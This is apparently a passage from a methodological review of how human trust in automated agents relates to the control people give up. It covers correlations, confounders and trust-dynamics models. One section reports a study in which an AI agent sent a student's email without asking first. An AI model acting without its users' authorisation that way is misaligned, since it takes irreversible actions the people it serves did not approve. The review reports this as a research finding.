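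The automation could still plausibly have helped, because a person handling four subtasks at once can neglect one of them. If the whole association were causal and followed the simple mixture formula, going from no automation to full automation would add 10.6 points. To test that, the time spent under automation would have to be independent of both the aviator's choice and the score. The simulator's software could force a handover at a preset time, and comparing trials with and without forced handovers would have been more informative.

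The researchers recommend developing trust measures that capture behaviour instead of belief. Their results are a good argument against this, because they could not have found the gap between belief and behaviour with a behavioural measure alone.

### Three comparisons in one correlation

Part of the contrast between −0.80 and 0.15 is only a matter of sign. Daronnat and colleagues correlated trust with the control people kept, whereas Patton's correlations are between trust and the control people gave up. The missile game's figure is therefore comparable to +0.80 in the review. To explain the remaining difference, it helps to separate three comparisons:

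- A correlation between people shows whether those who trust an agent more than other people do also give it more control.
- A correlation within a person shows whether someone gives up more control at times when their trust is higher than usual.
- A correlation between agents shows whether the agents that people trust more on average also get more control on average.

These can differ completely. In this invented example, three players each use a good agent and a poor one:

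| | Trust in good agent | Seconds of steering | Trust in poor agent | Seconds of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 7 | 4 | 1 | 24 |
| Player B | 8 | 7 | 2 | 27 |
| Player C | 9 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

With either agent, the correlation between trust and steering across the three players is zero, so knowing that player C is the most trusting doesn't help predict how much C steers compared with A and B. But pooling all six pairs of numbers gives a correlation of −0.96, because everyone trusts the poor agent less and steers more with it.

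The correlation within each player is also strongly negative here, but it doesn't show that lower trust made anyone steer more, because the agent changed at the same time. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between people, such as skill and general caution, but not the effects of anything that changes between rounds.

The missile game closely resembles this example, because the researchers pooled the ratings of five very different agents. Patton's correlations compare people.

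### Splitting the −0.80

We can use the published averages to estimate how much of the −0.80 comes from differences between the agents. The five agents' average trust ratings and average steering times correlate at −0.98, but this is based on only five points, and the researchers chose agents that differed greatly.

The pooled correlation combines this figure with the correlation left within agents:

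r_pooled = r_between · √(T·S) + r_within · √((1 − T)·(1 − S))

T is the share of the variance in trust that lies between agents, and S is the same share for steering time. For trust it is about 0.74. For steering, the variance of the five averages is 109.1. If the ± figures beside the averages are standard errors over 90 rounds, the variance within agents averages 91.3, so S is 109.1 / (109.1 + 91.3) = 0.54. With the unrounded values, the equation becomes

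−0.801 = −0.982 × 0.633 + r_within × 0.346

which gives −0.52 for the correlation within agents.

This calculation treats the published rank correlation as an ordinary one, which we can check against the regression results in the same paper. If the R² of 0.082 for steering time comes from a model without an intercept, as the earlier reconstruction suggests, the ordinary correlation is about −0.75, which leaves −0.37 within agents. The correlation within agents is therefore probably about −0.4, although it could be nearer −0.5.

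The other assumption, that the ± figures are standard errors over 90 rounds, matters more. If they were standard errors over 30 player averages, the same equation would give about +0.1, and the relationship within agents would nearly disappear. Ninety is more likely because it reproduces the published R² for age (0.686), whereas 30 gives 0.72. However, that check covers only the trust ratings, and the ± figures for steering times may have been calculated differently.

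A value near −0.4 also fits Daronnat's later experiments, which used more similar agents or a single one and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.31. This value is stronger than the average in Patton's review. The correlation mixes differences between players with changes from round to round, and players rated the agent just after finding out how much correction it needed. Most of the studies in the review involved other tasks, and some used automation that people could leave switched off.

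### Estimating the levels separately

Researchers who have the original data don't need to work backwards from averages. They can split each trust rating into parts and give each part its own coefficient. For the missile game, the model could be:

steering = agent effect + b₁·(player's average trust) + b₂·(player's trust in this agent − player's average trust) + b₃·(trust this round − player's trust in this agent) + player effect + error

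Suppose a player's average rating is 6 across all agents and 8 for Alpha, and the player gives Alpha a 9 in one round. The 9 splits into three parts: 6, +2 and +1. The coefficient b₁ compares players with one another. b₂ shows whether players steer less with agents they trust unusually highly, after accounting for how much players in general steer with each agent. b₃ compares rounds by the same player with the same agent.

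Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines effects that are the same for everyone, such as b₃, with an effect that varies from player to player. The player effect accounts for some people steering a lot whichever agent they have. It also keeps the analysis from treating 15 rounds by one person as rounds by 15 different people.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) used a simpler version with two levels. In the study, 56 students and other members of an Italian technical university answered questions about seven short videos. After seeing an answer presented as an AI's, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and then said whether, for a similar future task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check its output, or delegate fully.

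Across all 392 answers, trust and intended delegation had a rank correlation of 0.52. Chiatti and colleagues then separated each person's average trust from the deviations around it. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). That would raise a 50% chance of doing so to 94%. People whose average trust was one point higher than others' had odds about 80 times as high, though the interval runs from 28 to 231.

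These effects are much larger than those in Patton's review, but participants only stated an intention, moments after rating their trust, and their choice had no consequences. The AI's answers also differed from video to video, and a convincing answer could raise both trust and the willingness to delegate, as a good agent does in the missile game. Even when participants rated their trust at 3 or 4, they kept some control in 79% of cases, usually by choosing to check the output. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI-mediated financial advice, also found a clear association within people (a standardised coefficient of 0.53), but its measure of reliance was apparently a stated intention as well. The Army study, which logged what people did, found no such association.

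### Narrow ranges and noisy scales

A correlation depends on how much people or agents differ as well as on how closely trust and control go together. If everyone in a study has similar trust, small differences in trust have to compete with all the other influences on control, and the correlation shrinks. When the underlying relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation in the narrower sample is

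r_narrow = k·r / √(1 − r² + k²·r²)

where k is the standard deviation of trust in the narrower sample divided by that in the wider one. With k at 0.5, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28.

In the missile game, trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.8 across all agents but only about 2.0 within agents. The narrower range alone would reduce the correlation from −0.80 to −0.57, which is more than half of the drop to −0.4. Each extra point of trust went with 3.1 fewer seconds of steering between agents and, under the same assumptions as before, 1.8 to 2.5 fewer seconds within agents. The relationship was weaker within agents, but not by as much as the correlations suggest, so researchers should report slopes along with correlations.

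Measurement error also weakens correlations. If part of each trust rating is random, some people who seem to differ in trust don't really differ. The usual formula is

r_observed = r_true · √(q_trust · q_control)

where each q is the share of a measure's variance that reflects real differences and not error. If q is 0.7 for both measures, a true correlation of 0.21 will appear as 0.15. Even if half of the variance in both were noise, the true correlation behind Patton's average would be only 0.30.

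Besides being noisy, trust scales may measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) studied what trust scales measure and found two constructs. Two studies that both report a correlation with trust may therefore have measured different attitudes, and correcting for random error can't fix that.

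Measurement error and a narrow range of trust could together hide a moderate relationship. If q is 0.7 for both measures and the people in a study vary half as much in trust as the population of interest, an observed correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 0.40 in that population. Correcting for the narrow range makes sense when a study of a few similar volunteers is meant to describe the general public, but not when the volunteers already vary as much as the people the study is about. Someone who wants to predict use from an actual questionnaire should also not correct for measurement error, because the questionnaire will be just as noisy when they use it.

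## Accounting for other reasons people keep or give up control

Noisy scales, similar participants and other factors that affect control all weaken the correlation between trust and control. A player may keep control of the crosshair because they are confident in their own aim, or give it up because they have something more urgent to do. Leaving such a factor out of the analysis can make trust seem more or less important than it is, depending on how the factor relates to trust.

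Suppose that the control a person cedes depends on trust and on one other factor, Z:

control ceded = b·trust + g·Z + error

If a regression leaves out a factor Z that also affects how much control people give up, it will on average estimate the slope for trust as b + g·d instead of the true slope b. Here g is the effect of one point of Z on control given up, and d is the average difference in Z between people one point apart in trust. For example, suppose each point of trust makes people give up 5 percentage points more control, and each point of self-confidence makes them give up 5 less. If self-confidence is 0.4 points lower for each extra point of trust, the estimated slope is 5 + (−5)(−0.4) = 7, which is too high. If it is 0.4 points higher, the estimate is 3, which is too low. A factor unrelated to trust doesn't bias the slope, but it adds scatter and so lowers the correlation between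 trust and control given up.

### Self-confidence

In the 1990s, Lee and Moray, and separately Riley, suggested that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task. By this rule, if an expert and a trainee trust a pump controller equally, the trainee may use it while the expert, who is more self-confident, runs the pump by hand. Researchers usually test the rule by subtracting self-confidence from trust and checking whether the difference predicts use.

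Patton tested it in three experiments. In the first, 155 undergraduates, five of whom Patton excluded, ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck as soon as it was full while also matching package codes. An automated alert, correct for 13 of 15 trucks, could tell them when to dispatch. They tried the task with and without the alert, then chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice once with easy codes and once with hard ones. People who never chose the alert had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert. The gap was smallest among those who chose it both times.

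People chose the alert more than half of the time, even though their self-confidence was on average about one point higher than their trust on a 10-point scale. If people switched exactly where the two ratings were equal, they would be expected to use the alert less. However, trust was the average of four questions and self-confidence was a single question, so the same score may not mean the same thing on both. The experiment supports the idea that people use the alert more when their trust is higher relative to their self-confidence, but it doesn't establish the exact point at which they switch.

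In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online tried to work out which ship on a screen was hunting or shadowing their own. They did 16 trials alone, 16 with an aid that highlighted suspicious ships, and then 8 in which they could switch the aid on. The difference between trust and self-confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with use of the aid (p = 0.06). Patton counts this as support for the rule, but the correlation was not significant at the usual threshold, and trust alone had a similar correlation with use (0.25). People's accuracy without the aid was unrelated to how often they used it (0.007), so measuring how well people perform alone can't replace asking them about their self-confidence.

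The rule had its strongest support in the third experiment, in which 86 people did the same task. Use had a correlation of 0.32 with the difference, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.12 with trust. The difference predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence alone, and a difference between two ratings can predict use even if only one of them matters. Giving each rating its own coefficient is more informative, because the rule implies that the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. In Patton's regression they were 0.39 for trust and −0.53 for self-confidence, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.14, which fits the rule. But when Patton added the number of ships to the model, trust no longer predicted use, while self-confidence still did.

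Patton also asked people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.24 with use of the automation, although they should predict use especially well if people decide by making this comparison.

In all three experiments, people rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing whether to use the automation. Someone who had just done a block alone might have felt more confident because of the practice. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) avoided this problem by collecting the ratings before the behaviour that the ratings were meant to predict. Eighty students sorted faulty products from good ones by the length of a bar, first alone and then with an alarm system. Half got a system that was better than they were at telling the two apart, and half got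 one that was worse.

Self-confidence did not predict how much people used either system. Students also followed the worse system to some extent, although they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, and this made their decisions less accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork, so they feel they should contribute and also take some notice of their partner. People may also weigh trust against self-confidence when deciding whether to switch automation on, but not when advice is always on the screen. The study could also have missed a modest effect. If the true correlation were −0.28, as in Patton's third experiment, a sample of 80 would fail to detect it nearly three times in ten.

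Trust correlated with reliance at 0.31, where reliance was measured as how much more readily people passed a product when the system showed green. But this figure pools data from two systems of different quality. Differences between the systems accounted for about 30% of the variance in trust and 21% of the variance in reliance, which alone produces a correlation of √(0.30 × 0.21) = 0.25. Among people who used the same system, the correlation was only about 0.1. The study is therefore weak evidence that trust matters more than self-confidence.

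Leaving out self-confidence can bias the estimated effect of trust in either direction. The three correlations in Patton's last experiment are consistent only if people who trusted the aid more were also slightly more self-confident (a correlation of about 0.2, assuming the two ratings varied equally). In that case, leaving out self-confidence makes trust look less important than it is. The bias would be in the opposite direction if skilled people were both more confident and quicker to notice the agent's mistakes.

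Ratings of trust and self-confidence do not always explain shifts in control. In the warehouse study, people who started without the alert later chose it more often than those who started with it, although the average gap between trust and self-confidence was practically the same in both groups. Perhaps the alert's benefit was easier to see after struggling without it. An experiment that always begins with a solo session, as the missile game did, may therefore find more reliance on the agent than one that begins with the agent.

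### Workload

A busy person may hand over control to an agent they distrust. Suppose a player hits 50% of missiles when aiming is their only task, and correctly believes that the agent hits 30%. If the player also has to answer radio calls and can hit only 20% while doing so, it makes sense to let the agent aim, even though the player's opinion of it hasn't changed. Handing over could be sensible even if the player still aimed better than the agent, if the calls mattered more than the extra missiles. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks.

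Patton's third experiment shows how far load can shift control when trust hardly changes:

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid switched on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Average trust | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Average self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |

The fall in self-confidence could explain part of the increase in use, but probably not all of it. In the regression that included trust, self-confidence and perceived difficulty, the odds of using the aid were still nearly five times as high with 28 ships as with 2.

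The other two experiments found weaker evidence that load affects whether people use an aid. Harder package codes in the warehouse cut matching accuracy from 93% to 81% and correct dispatches from 63% to 57%, but had no significant effect on whether people chose the alert. People's self-confidence in dispatching hardly fell, so they may not have noticed that they were doing worse. The codes were also a separate task that the alert didn't help with. In the second experiment, people used the aid more with 20 ships than with 5 (63% of trials against 52%), but the test across all four levels of difficulty was not significant. The aid's accuracy fell from 89% to 62% as ships were added, which may have offset some of the effect of load.

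Earlier studies also disagree about how workload affects trust and reliance, according to Patton's review. Chien and colleagues found that people trusted and complied with the automation more under high load. Zhang and Yang found no effect on trust or reliance, although people looked at the automated task less. Karpinsky and colleagues found that people both looked at it less and trusted the automation less. People might look less because they are relying more on a system they distrust, or because they need to look elsewhere.

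Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating different things as workload. Researchers can count the ships on the screen, measure how much performance drops or ask people how hard they are working, and these methods can give different results. In Patton's regression, the number of ships predicted use but perceived workload did not. The Army aviators, by contrast, complied with more prompts when they reported a higher workload. Patton tried to separate perceived from actual difficulty by showing people either 2 or 28 ships before showing them 15, but both groups found 15 ships about equally hard.

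Load generally pushes people to cede control, so leaving it out of the analysis can bias the estimated link between trust and ceding control. If load lowers trust, as Karpinsky and colleagues found, the link will look too weak and could even look negative. If load raises trust, the link will look too strong. Keeping the amount of work constant avoids both problems. When that isn't possible, researchers should record load separately for the automated task and for other tasks.

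### Stakes and reversibility

The consequences of an error also affect how much trust a person needs before handing over a task. Say a person believes that an agent will succeed with probability p. Delegating saves them B if it succeeds and costs them L if it fails. Handing over without checking is worthwhile when

p·B > (1 − p)·L, or p > L / (B + L)

If success saves five minutes and an error takes five minutes to undo, delegating is worthwhile when p is above 0.5. If the error is an email that can't be recalled and does as much harm as two hours of lost work, p must be above 120/125, or 0.96. Someone who thinks the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task should therefore delegate the first but not the second.

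Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, examined how people's preferences differ between tasks. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. The students worked on a test computer with invented documents. After each task they answered questions about the agent on a scale from 1 to 5, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

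| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email task had the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish for approval. Pochampally and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the email could not be undone and was visible to someone else. They conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the result, because they had rated the assignment check as having higher stakes. In that check, the agent only reported which file was ready, and the student could verify that before submitting anything. All 20 students wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking, but many still thought the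 email was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the person accepts the work but regrets that the agent acted without authorisation.

The students may have had low trust in the agent with the email simply because they thought it did worse at that than at anything else. Their ratings of its success explain less convincingly why they wanted to approve its actions first, since they rated the schedule half a point less successful than the assignment check but wanted approval about equally for both. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once. A better test would use the same email each time and vary whether the agent sends it or saves it as a draft, and whether it goes to a professor or back to the student.

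The study also measured people's wish for control, not how much control they kept. A follow-up could let students set the agent's permissions for each task and log their choices.

Pooling tasks with different stakes can easily exaggerate the link between trust and control. Across the five task averages, trust and the wish to approve correlate at −0.96. Without the email task, the correlation is +0.40, although that figure means little because it is based on four nearly equal trust averages. The email task produces the whole negative relationship, and any feature of that task could be responsible. Comparing people on the same task removes this bias.

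### Beliefs about capability and intention

A person may think an agent competent and still keep control because it seems to pursue the wrong goal. Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), separated beliefs about competence and goals in an online game with 400 people. Players earned points when a simulated drone completed missions. In each round they could let it choose between two locations, or give up some of their points to choose for it. The drone was either good or bad at flying in poor weather, and either sought or avoided risk. After five rounds of searching for targets, players decided whether to delegate mapping and firefighting missions, whose results they did not see.

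The researchers told half of the players that a robot was making the choices and the other half that another person was. In the robot group, players who thought the drone more capable trusted it more and delegated more often. The effect of believing that the drone took risks depended on which location the player preferred. Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement with that belief cut the odds of delegating to about a sixth among players who preferred the safer location, but raised them about ninefold among those who preferred the riskier one.

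Overall trust did not fully explain the decision. A model with only the trust rating fitted much worse than the full model, by 82 points on the AIC, which weighs fit against the number of variables. Removing only beliefs about intention from the full model made it worse by almost the same amount (84 points), so these beliefs seem to account for most of what the trust rating did not explain. However, players gave the ratings after deciding, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choices.

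Trust can also differ between groups that give up similar amounts of control. Among players working with identical software, those who thought their partner was a person reported more trust than those who thought it was a robot, but they didn't delegate significantly more often.

If believing that an agent is capable makes people trust it more and also gives them a separate reason to delegate, leaving out that belief exaggerates the effect of trust. But if the belief affects delegation only by raising trust, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Beliefs about the agent's intention create a different problem when participants have different preferences, because the same belief can make some people more willing to delegate and others less. Xie and colleagues handled this by asking players which option they would choose themselves. The problem hardly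 arises in the missile game, since the player and the agent share the goal of hitting missiles.

### The value of control itself

Some people keep control because they like having it, even if it doesn't improve the result. The drone game could help measure this preference. Before deciding whether to take over, players said where they would send the drone and where they thought it would go on its own. When the two answers matched, a player who took over gave up points for a choice they expected the drone to make anyway. Xie and colleagues did not report how often this happened. These players could also have taken over in case their prediction was wrong, so a cleaner test would tell players the drone's choice first and then vary how many points they must give up to take over. The most points a player is willing to give up would show how much they value control.

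Many people also seem to want a final say after they have delegated. One student in the OpenClaw study told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. In Pochampally and colleagues' recruitment survey of 64 students, only 6% preferred to delegate fully and 5% to do everything themselves.

Research on remotely steered robots suggests that people will give up some control if performance improves enough. *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation* (Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher, 2023) cites an experiment by You and colleagues in which users accepted less control and less predictable movement only in return for significant gains in performance.

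One experiment shows that people can have less control without feeling that they do. Twenty people used hand movements to guide a robot arm through tasks such as writing and pouring. In one condition, the arm tried to copy the hand exactly. In the other, it could adjust details that didn't matter to the task, such as the tilt of the pen, to move more smoothly. People had less direct control in the second condition but felt more in control, trusted the robot more and performed at least as well. They may care mainly about controlling the result. If so, a measure of control that counts every movement equally would overstate what they had given up. Asking people how much in control they felt would show where their experience differed from that measure.

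Researchers can measure people's general preference for keeping control with a questionnaire on *locus of control*, which is how far people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues found that people who strongly believe this had trouble giving up control to an autonomous system. If such people also rate agents as less trustworthy, leaving the preference out of the analysis makes trust look more influential than it is. If their ratings are no different, the preference only adds unexplained variation. Even comparing each person with themselves may not completely remove the preference's effect, because the preference could grow when a mistake would have serious consequences.

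## Following trust and control through time

A liking for control or a hard task can affect trust and control at once, and measurements from a single occasion can't show which of the two changed first. Researchers who record performance, trust and control in every round can check whether trust changes after performance does, and whether control changes after trust does. They typically fit equations like these:

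trust(t) = a·trust(t − 1) + b·performance(t) + error

control ceded(t) = c·control ceded(t − 1) + d·trust(t − 1) + error

Here t is the number of the round, and people rate their trust at the end of each round. These are called lagged models because they use values from earlier rounds. The coefficient d shows whether a person's trust after one round helps predict how much control they cede in the next, beyond what their earlier behaviour predicts. Without the term for earlier control, a player who always trusts the agent and always lets it steer would make trust in one round seem to cause people to cede control in the next. Swapping trust and control in the second equation tests whether people come to trust an agent after ceding control to it.

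### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray built models of this kind in the early 1990s. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, and could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Their trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

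Lee and Moray first predicted each rating from the plant's performance in the same trial and whether a fault had occurred. Such a model has no memory, so it can't explain why trust stays low once the plant is working again. They therefore added the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation as

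T(t) = φ₁·T(t − 1) + A₁·P(t) + A₁φ₂·P(t − 1) + A₂·F(t) + A₂φ₃·F(t − 1) + a(t)

T is trust, P is the plant's output divided by its input, F is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not, and a(t) is random noise. The value of φ₁ determines how much trust carries over from one trial to the next.

An example with invented coefficients shows how this works. Suppose that P is a percentage and

T(t) = 0.6·T(t − 1) + 0.032·P(t) + 0.008·P(t − 1) − 2·F(t) − 0.5·F(t − 1)

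If performance stays at 80%, trust settles at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.04 × 80 = 8. A fault on trial 26 cuts performance to 60% for that trial only. Trust on trial 26 is then 4.8 + 1.92 + 0.64 − 2 = 5.36, and it recovers like this:

| Trial | 25 | 26 (fault) | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Trust | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

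The plant returns to normal on trial 27, but trust is still half a point low on trial 30. From trial 28 on, trust closes 40% of its remaining gap with each trial. A researcher who compared only trials 27 to 31 would see trust rise by two points while performance stayed the same, and might conclude that performance is unrelated to trust.

Memory also makes the effect of a lasting change in performance grow over later trials. With these coefficients, if performance falls by 10 percentage points and stays there, trust drops by 0.32 points in the first trial and eventually by a total of 10 × 0.04 / (1 − 0.6) = 1 point.

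### Adding self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. In the second, Lee modelled how much people used each of the three automatic controllers from their trust, self-confidence and individual bias towards manual or automatic control. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use. Lee and Moray published this work in 1994 under the same title, and it is the main source of the rule that compares trust with self-confidence.

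Those high percentages don't show how much trust contributed. People who leave a pump on automatic in one trial will probably do the same in the next, whether or not they trust it. If use in successive trials had a correlation of 0.85, use in the previous trial alone would explain 72% of the variance (0.85 squared). The individual biases also explained some of the variance. In the third experiment, which repeated the second with different faults, these biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. To isolate the contribution of trust, one would compare the full model with one that included only earlier use and the biases.

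In the fourth experiment, people monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. A log of the pump settings alone would not show this extra monitoring.

When people did change their settings, they switched to manual control more readily than to automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand, very few switched to automatic control. They kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. An equation with one trust coefficient that applies equally in both directions would not reproduce this difference.

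It is also unclear how well results from these plants replicate. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's pasteuriser study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, and found patterns inconsistent with theirs. Muir and Moray's experiment was separate from Lee and Moray's but used the same kind of plant.

### What moves trust from one trial to the next

Two faults in 60 trials give little information about how people react to faults. Yang and colleagues collected far more data by having 75 people each do 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial, a person picked which of two pictures they had seen before, saw a computer's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the computer on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

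Trust rose when the computer was right and fell by more when it was wrong. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised it more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. So trust depended on the team's result as well as on the computer's own performance.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to biases in judgement. Some of it seems reasonable, though, because a computer's bad advice harms someone who gives up a correct answer to follow it, but not someone who ignores it. A lagged model therefore needs separate terms for agent performance and team performance.

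People also differ a great deal in how their trust changes. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked people's trust in an automated car from one intersection to the next. Average trust fell significantly after the car's errors, then grew back more slowly than it had grown at the start. But some people began with high trust and kept it throughout. An average curve, or a model that gives everyone the same coefficients, would describe them badly.

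### Inferring trust from moment to moment

Lee and Moray's equation needs a rating after every trial. A robot that has to respond to a loss of trust within seconds can't keep asking for ratings, so later researchers tried to infer trust between them. The best-documented attempt is OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu developed with Gregory Dudek at McGill University. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) tested it on 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths.

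The drone steered itself, and a person could take over by pushing a stick and hand back control by releasing it. Each person completed ten recorded sessions of about a minute and rated their trust after each one. During the flight, the display prompted them every 5 to 10 seconds to press a button to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

OPTIMo divides a session into short windows of, for example, three seconds. It uses five inputs: how well the drone performed, whether the person took over, whether they had an outside reason to (such as a new target), any button press and any rating. It keeps a probability for each of 300 possible trust values between 0 and 1, and updates these probabilities in two steps.

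The first step predicts how trust should move, given the drone's performance p in this window and the last:

expected trust = previous trust + b₀ + b₁·p(t) + b₂·[p(t) − p(t − 1)]

Xu fitted the coefficients separately for each person. For one participant they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029, so their expected trust rises by 0.0064 in each good window, drops by 0.0118 in the first window of a failure and drops by 0.0089 in each further one. Nine seconds of failure lowers expected trust by about 0.030, and it doesn't fully recover until the fifth good window afterwards.

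The second step compares the prediction with what the person did. Each possible value of trust implies some probability of taking over, and OPTIMo gives more weight to the values that make the person's actual behaviour likely. Suppose it considers trust of 0.80 and 0.85 equally probable, with no recent change in trust and no outside reason to intervene. By this participant's coefficients, the chance of taking over is 99.6% at 0.80 and about 9% at 0.85. If the person takes over, the probability of the lower value rises from 50% to

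0.996 / (0.996 + 0.088) = 92%

If the person leaves the drone alone, it falls below 1%. Button presses and ratings adjust the probabilities in the same way.

Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict their ratings in the last five. The typical error on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with windows as long as a session. A version of Lee and Moray's equation fitted to everyone's data at once had an error of 0.14, but it used a measure of performance that a robot would not normally have during a flight. When Xu fitted that equation to each person separately, using only the information a robot would have, the error was 0.32.

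Predicted and actual ratings correlated significantly for a third of the participants, and their average correlation was about 0.9. That average is less informative than it looks because each person had only five ratings to predict. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to reach the significance threshold Xu used, so the average of the significant correlations was almost bound to be high. A useful further test would compare OPTIMo with simply repeating each person's last known rating.

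Researchers can't use OPTIMo's estimates to test whether changes in trust come before changes in control, because the model assumes that low trust makes people take over and lowers its estimate of trust when they do. Xu also computes a smoothed version that estimates trust at each moment from the whole recording. In that version, trust may appear to fall just before a person takes over because the estimate already includes data from the takeover. OPTIMo may still be good enough for a robot that has to decide when to slow down.

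The raw ratings are more useful for this purpose. Participants flew every scenario twice. Their trust ratings differed significantly between the two flights, but their takeover rate did not. Across sessions, ratings were much more closely related to how often people intervened than to how often the drone failed, similar to what Desai and colleagues found with other robots. It remains unclear whether trust influenced how often people intervened or the other way around.

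Later models combine or replace these ideas. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) merges Lee and Moray's equation with OPTIMo and adds the person's own performance. Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) takes a different Bayesian approach, in which trust follows a beta distribution. In effect, the model keeps running scores of successes and failures, and average trust is the successes' share of the total. If the scores are 8 and 2, trust is 0.80, and a failure that adds 3 to the failure score lowers trust to 8/13, or 0.62. If the scores are 80 and 20 after much longer experience, the same failure lowers trust only to 80/103, or 0.78. Each outcome therefore changes trust less as experience grows, whereas in Lee and Moray's equation a fault has the same effect on trial 40 as on trial 26.

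### Five trials with a shared robot

*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) followed trust in a task in which twenty people guided a simulated robot through a disaster site to find a victim and return. They could steer the robot with a joypad or click on a destination and let it find its own way. For ten people, only the operator could switch between the two modes. The other ten used a *mixed-initiative* system, in which the robot could also switch modes if it was making poor progress.

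Each operator did the same task five times. In each trial, a 30-second puzzle distracted the operator at one point, and noise in the robot's laser sensor disrupted its navigation at another. After each trial, operators answered two questions about their trust in the robot on a five-point scale.

In the mixed-initiative group, average trust rose significantly, from 4.6 out of 5 in the first trial to 4.9 in the last. It dipped in the fourth trial, when three people gave lower ratings, and recovered in the fifth. In the other group, average trust rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not significant. These results don't establish that trust grew faster with the mixed-initiative system, because the increases differ by only 0.1 and the researchers did not test that difference. The mixed-initiative group's ratings also had little room to rise from 4.6.

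Trust did not correlate with the share of time people left the robot in autonomous mode, which averaged almost 80% in both groups. The repeated measurements could have shown whether a change in trust preceded a change in control, but Chiou and colleagues averaged each person's results over the five trials before calculating correlations, so they only compared people with one another. With ten people per group, they could also have detected only a very strong relationship.

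### When people see only what they allow the agent to do

Repeated measurement can mislead when people's choices determine what they learn. For example, two people, A and B, use an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, and each expects to succeed 60% of the time without it. At the start, A expects the agent to succeed 65% of the time and B expects 55%, so A hands over the task and B keeps it. After each round with the agent in control, a person's expectation of the agent moves a quarter of the way towards its true success rate. After a round without the agent, it stays the same because they have seen nothing new.

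| Start of round | A's trust | B's trust | B's trust if a display shows what the agent would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% | 61% |
| 3 | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| 5 | 75% | 55% | 72% |
| 10 | 79% | 55% | 78% |

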